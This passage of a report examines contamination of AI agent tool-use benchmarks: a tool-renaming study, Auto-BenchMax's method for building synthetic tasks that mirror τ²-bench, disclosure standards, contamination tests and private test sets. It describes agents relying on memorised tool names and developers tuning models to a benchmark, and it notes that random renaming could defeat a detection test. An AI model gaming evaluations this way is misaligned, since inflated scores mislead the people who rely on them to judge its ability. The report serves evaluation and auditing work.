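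|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Not known to be | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Not known to be | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Not known to be | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-14b | Yes | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | Yes | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

AgentLM-14b had the highest score of the five with the original names but lost nearly all of it when synonyms replaced them. It may have kept using the old names, as other trained agents did in their transcripts. One kept sending `click` even though the software had told it that only `find` and `press` were valid. Untrained models almost never used an old name.

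GPT-5-mini did about as well with synonyms as with the original names but far worse with symbols, so symbols can make a task harder even for a model without this training. The drop with synonyms is therefore better evidence that AgentLM depended on the original names. The effect also varied between environments. On AgentBench's database tasks, AgentLM-14b stayed at about 38 in all three versions, while AgentLM-70b fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms.

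An agent whose score drops after renaming may still have learned something useful. Gu and colleagues also trained four newer models on runs from a second benchmark, AgentGym, and tested each model before and after training. The table gives four of the results, with the two renamed versions averaged.

| Environment and model | Original names, before and after | New names, before and after |
|---|---|---|
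| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8, 86.4 | 13.9, 82.6 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1, 86.2 | 53.0, 63.3 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-4B | 7.5, 30.5 | 6.0, 7.5 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46.0, 51.0 | 49.5, 37.0 |

After the renaming, Qwen3-8B kept about 90% of its gain on WebShop and about 40% on SciWorld, a set of science experiments in text. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Gemma3-4B lost almost all of its gain, and Qwen3-8B did worse than before training. With the original names, training had improved the scores in all four cases.

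In a further test, Gu and colleagues gave the agent both names for every action and counted how often it used each:

```
reliance = exp( mean over tasks of log( (n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1) ) )
```

A value of 1 means no preference, and higher values mean that the agent prefers the names from its training. AgentLM-70b had a value of 9.9 on ALFWorld but 0.93 on WebShop, where renaming had cut its score from 50 to 2. A value near 1 therefore doesn't show that an agent can do the tasks without the names from its training.

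A model's reliance on names can also change during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the AgentLM data. Early on, its score on the database tasks rose with the original names and fell with the new ones, but the score with the new names later recovered. A developer who keeps the version that scores best on the original benchmark may therefore keep one that relies heavily on the original names.

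The study shows that this kind of dependence occurs, but the models it trained are small and it did not cover τ-bench. Whether today's leading models have it on τ²-bench is an open question.

### Synthetic tasks that resemble the benchmark

Auto-BenchMax is a public project that turns a benchmark into training data. *Auto-BenchMax* (2026), a write-up on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, explains the method. The method starts with the benchmark's grading code, because the type of grader determines when the program makes the answer key.

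If a fixed rule decides the grade, for example by comparing database states, the program first builds a correct outcome from records that exist in the environment. It runs the benchmark's own grader to confirm that this outcome scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. It then polishes the wording of the request, has a model attempt it, and keeps the runs that score 1.

If a language model judges free-form answers, as on MCP-Atlas, the program writes the answer key last. A strong model carries out a request in the real environment, and the program extracts checkable facts from its answer to use as the key. The program discards the task if the answer yields fewer than three facts.

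The training tasks also have to resemble the benchmark statistically. An early set of 1,000 synthetic retail tasks lowered the model's score, and a comparison with the 114 official tasks showed why:

| | Official tasks | First synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per task (mean) | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Tasks with two or more writes | 39% | 0% |
| Tasks that require reporting information to the user | 33% | 0% |

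The model had learned to find the user, read one order, make one change and stop. When the author corrected the proportions of the synthetic tasks, the score still stalled at 65.8%, because the official tasks contained finer subtypes that the synthetic ones lacked. The author's rule is to compute the same statistics for both sets of tasks and treat every difference as a bug.

After one round of this, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B rose from 36.0% to 85.1% on τ²-bench telecom and from 19.1% to 40.4% on MCP-Atlas's public tasks. The published data from that round contain only 1,312 training examples. The telecom scores correspond to 41 and 97 of 114 tasks, so they apparently cover the whole telecom set, not just the test split.

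Telecom tasks are unusually easy to imitate because Sierra's program can compose 2,285 of them and the benchmark uses only 114. A developer who ran the program would have another 2,171 to train on. Some developers may have done this to reach 99%, but it is impossible to tell from their scores. Small models match much larger ones on telecom, which is consistent with such training but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the tasks have become easy.

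People disagree about whether this kind of training is cheating. The tasks are new, so the model never sees a test answer, but the developer studies the test set closely and leaves out any kind of task that the test lacks. Auto-BenchMax presents the method, but also warns that public benchmarks are no longer a reliable measure and advises companies to build more internal tests. *Why I Built This Benchmark* (2026) compares the practice to phone makers sending reviewers specially tuned devices. It calls this gaming the benchmark, though not "some unforgivable evil". Its claim that many vendors do this is a suspicion, not a finding about any particular model.

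Developers also differ in how they label τ²-bench. *AutoForge* (2025), which describes training in automatically built environments, classes τ-bench and τ²-bench as "in-domain" tests and adds a benchmark with a different tool-call format to test generalisation. The developers of Davinci-Tool, another model trained partly in synthetic environments, call τ²-bench "held-out".

The most workable standard is for developers to disclose how they trained their models. A developer who reports that the training tasks copy the structure of τ²-bench can honestly present the score as evidence of skill on that kind of task. A developer who leaves out the training and presents the same score as evidence of general skill with tools misleads readers.

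### Training that carries over to new tools

Synthetic training can also produce skills that work elsewhere. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, trained the same base model as Auto-BenchMax on a much broader set of data:

| | Auto-BenchMax | Davinci-Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,312 published examples, matched to the benchmarks | 30,395 successful runs from many environments |
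| τ²-bench | 36.0% to 85.1% (telecom) | 52.4% to 88.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | 19.1% to 40.4% | 16.9% to 56.2% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | Not reported | 30.4% to 62.8% |

About half of Davinci-Tool's training runs come from eight families of existing software environments, and the rest from 191 synthetic domains. In the existing environments, a model first explores and records what it achieved. A request is then written that would lead to that outcome. The software restores the starting state, has a model carry out the request and keeps the run only if it passes the checks.

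Training the model to imitate these runs produced most of the improvement and raised its τ²-bench score to 85.1%. Yuan and colleagues gained the remaining few points by returning to chosen moments in the synthetic tasks, letting the model try different next steps, and training it to prefer the steps that led to success.

On MCP-Atlas, the broad data raised the score by 39 points and the matched data by 21. A large gain on a benchmark therefore doesn't require training on copies of its tasks, although Davinci-Tool used over 20 times as many examples as the matched data. Davinci-Tool's "held-out" label is still worth checking, since some of its 191 domains may resemble an airline or a phone company.

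In a more systematic study at Apple, *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 synthetic tasks. A language model wrote 64 apps with database schemas and a median of 144 tools per app. For each task, it also wrote a request, a starting database, a checking program and a solution. The researchers kept a task only if the checker rejected the starting state and accepted the state the solution produced. A strong model then attempted the tasks, and the models under study learned from its successful runs.

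Szot and colleagues varied the number of apps, the number of tasks per app, the number of different starting databases for each task, and the amount of irrelevant data in each database. They tested the models on AppWorld, the multi-turn part of BFCL, and ASTRA-Bench, all of which have tools and tasks that were not used in training.

With a small budget, writing more tasks for the same apps worked well. As the budget grew, new apps and databases became more valuable than new tasks. A formula that included the mix of tasks, apps and databases predicted the scores of the largest training runs with an average error of 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula that counted only tasks. Models trained on the best mix scored an average of 30.5 percentage points higher than models trained on an earlier collection of 335,000 simulated runs.

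This fits the results of the renaming study. An agent trained on one set of tool names can succeed by memorising them, but one that has to look up tools across 64 apps has more reason to read the descriptions. Nobody has checked this explanation by renaming AppWorld's tools and testing Apple's models on them.

Apple's result is limited evidence of general skill. The study's synthetic apps, which include shopping, music, finance and messaging, resemble AppWorld's everyday apps, and the agents write Python in both. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best mix using scores on the same benchmarks used in the final comparison. They left out benchmarks in which a simulated user is the main difficulty, so the study provides little evidence about performance on τ²-bench.

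### Tests for contamination

An outsider rarely sees a model's training data and has to infer contamination from its behaviour. Four tests can help, but each of them misses something:

| Test | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the tools | Reliance on names from training | Memorised records |
| Replace the records | Memorised answers | Practice in the same environment |
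| Use a new domain | Skill that is limited to the benchmark | The reason for a low score |
| Look for agreement with wrong keys | Exposure to the keys or to the grader | Training on synthetic tasks with correct keys |

Renaming takes little work, because the database and the answer keys can stay the same apart from the names. But an agent that remembers the item number of Mei's bottle can still enter it, whatever the tool is called. Developers could also defeat the test by training on many random names. The evaluator also needs other agents' results to check that the new names haven't made the tasks harder.

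Replacing the records works best when it makes the old answer wrong. In Mei's task, the returned bottle is worth $54.04 and the two exchanges save $41.64. If a new database prices the bottle at $34.04, the exchanges become the better choice by $7.60, and an agent that still returns the bottle has probably either remembered the old answer or failed to compare the two amounts. An agent trained on Auto-BenchMax's data would pass this test, because it has practised this kind of task with other records.

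Chance also limits what such a comparison can show. If an agent scores about 85% on 114 old tasks and is then tested on 114 unrelated new ones, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of almost 5 points, so only a drop of around 10 points or more could clearly be distinguished from chance. Keeping each old request and changing only the database records behind it gives matched pairs, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

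A new domain is the only one of the four tests that can expose training on synthetic copies with varied names and records. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a testbed for agents that prepare training data, includes a similar test. The agent uses scores on one task to improve its data, and the evaluators also test the resulting model on a different, hidden task. A large gain on the visible task with none on the hidden task is a sign of what its designers call "benchmaxxing".

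A finished model's low score in a new domain is harder to interpret, because the domain may be more difficult. New tasks in old domains have the same problem. In τᶜ-bench, for example, much of the drop came from added difficulty. A developer can solve this by testing the model in both the old and new domains before and after training. An outsider with only the final model has to compare it with others of similar strength and see whether its drop is unusually large.

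Wrong answer keys give the most direct evidence of contamination, because an agent working only from the policy and the records is unlikely to match them. Suppose an uncontaminated agent matches each of five wrong keys 2% of the time. If the matches are independent, its chance of matching at least three is about 1 in 13,000.

A match with a wrong answer key is stronger evidence of exposure to the benchmark when the mistake is an unlikely one. One faulty τ-bench key awards a $150 certificate that the policy forbids, which an overgenerous agent could do without having seen the key. Another exchanges an item for the identical item, which is a much less likely mistake. Even a match on that key doesn't prove that the model read it, because a model trained by trial and error on the original tasks could learn the same action from the grader's rewards. Agreement with wrong keys therefore can't distinguish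 leaked keys from training on the test tasks, though either would make the score poor evidence of ability.

Researchers can also use this test on the tasks whose answer keys Sierra corrected in March 2026. If an agent repeatedly produces the old, wrong outcome on these tasks, it was probably exposed to the old version. An agent that passes all these tests may still have trained on the benchmark, because it could have learned the corrected keys too.

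### Private test sets and outside audits

Tencent keeps E-Bench's environments and tasks private to prevent training for the benchmark, according to Zheng and colleagues. They also argue that benchmarks built on real systems can be hard to decontaminate, because a model may already know the facts, the interface or the usual workflow. A model can't know E-Bench's records in advance because they are invented, but it may well know how a music app works.

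The tasks are private, but to test a model that runs on another company's servers, Tencent has to send that company the requests and tool results, though not the answer keys. Tencent also develops models, and its Hunyuan model team helped build the benchmark. The results give no sign that Tencent used this advantage, since its own model, Hy3, came seventh of eleven without code.

The larger problem with keeping a benchmark private is that outsiders can't check it for faults. Amazon's researchers were able to correct τ-bench's answer keys because Sierra had published them, and Liu used published files to find the errors in HAL's scores and costs. If 10% of E-Bench's answer keys were wrong, only Tencent could find out. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argues more generally that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on.

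The best compromise for a new benchmark with several environments is probably to publish one in full, with its tasks, answer keys and grading code, and keep the others private. Outsiders could then check the method and the software, and developers could practise on the public environment. Scores on the private ones would show whether that practice carries over.

A builder with only one environment can split its tasks at random into a public half and a private half. If an agent's score drops from the public half to the private half by much more than other agents' scores do, the agent has probably trained on the public tasks. With 150 tasks in each half and scores around 75%, the gap between the halves has a standard error of 5 points, so this method too would reveal only large effects. It would also miss training on synthetic copies of the tasks, which raises scores on both halves alike.

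Outsiders can still audit private tasks. The builder could let two reviewers from another organisation read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number of faults they find. If they check 60 tasks and find no faults, the share of faulty tasks is probably below 5%. When the builder replaces the private tasks, it could publish the old ones so that anyone can check the scores agents earned on them.
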